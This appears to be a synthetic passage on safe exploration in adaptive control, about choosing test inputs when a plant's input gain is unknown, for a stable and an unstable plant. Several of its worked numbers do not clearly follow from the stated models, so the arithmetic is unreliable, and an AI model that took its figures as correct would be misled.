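In the first example, the test input of 0.475 was safe only because b was at most 2. If the failure had raised b to 3, the first test would have moved the state to about 1.4 and violated the constraint before the measurement revealed the mistake.

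If the plant stays at rest, an engineer can allow for a wider range of b with little delay. If b can be as large as 100, the first safe input is only 0.0095. But if b is actually 1 and the disturbance is zero, the next safe inputs are 0.15, 0.71 and 0.89, so the wider range delays the controller by about two tests.

For an unstable plant, the same caution can leave no safe input. Suppose the next state is 2x + b·u + w and x is currently 0.6. If b is at most 2, an input of −0.96 keeps the next state within 0.77 of zero and lets the controller estimate b accurately enough to recover. If b can be as large as 10, the controller needs a negative input with a magnitude of at least 0.5 in case b is 0.5, but no more than 0.215 in case b is 10, so no input is safe.
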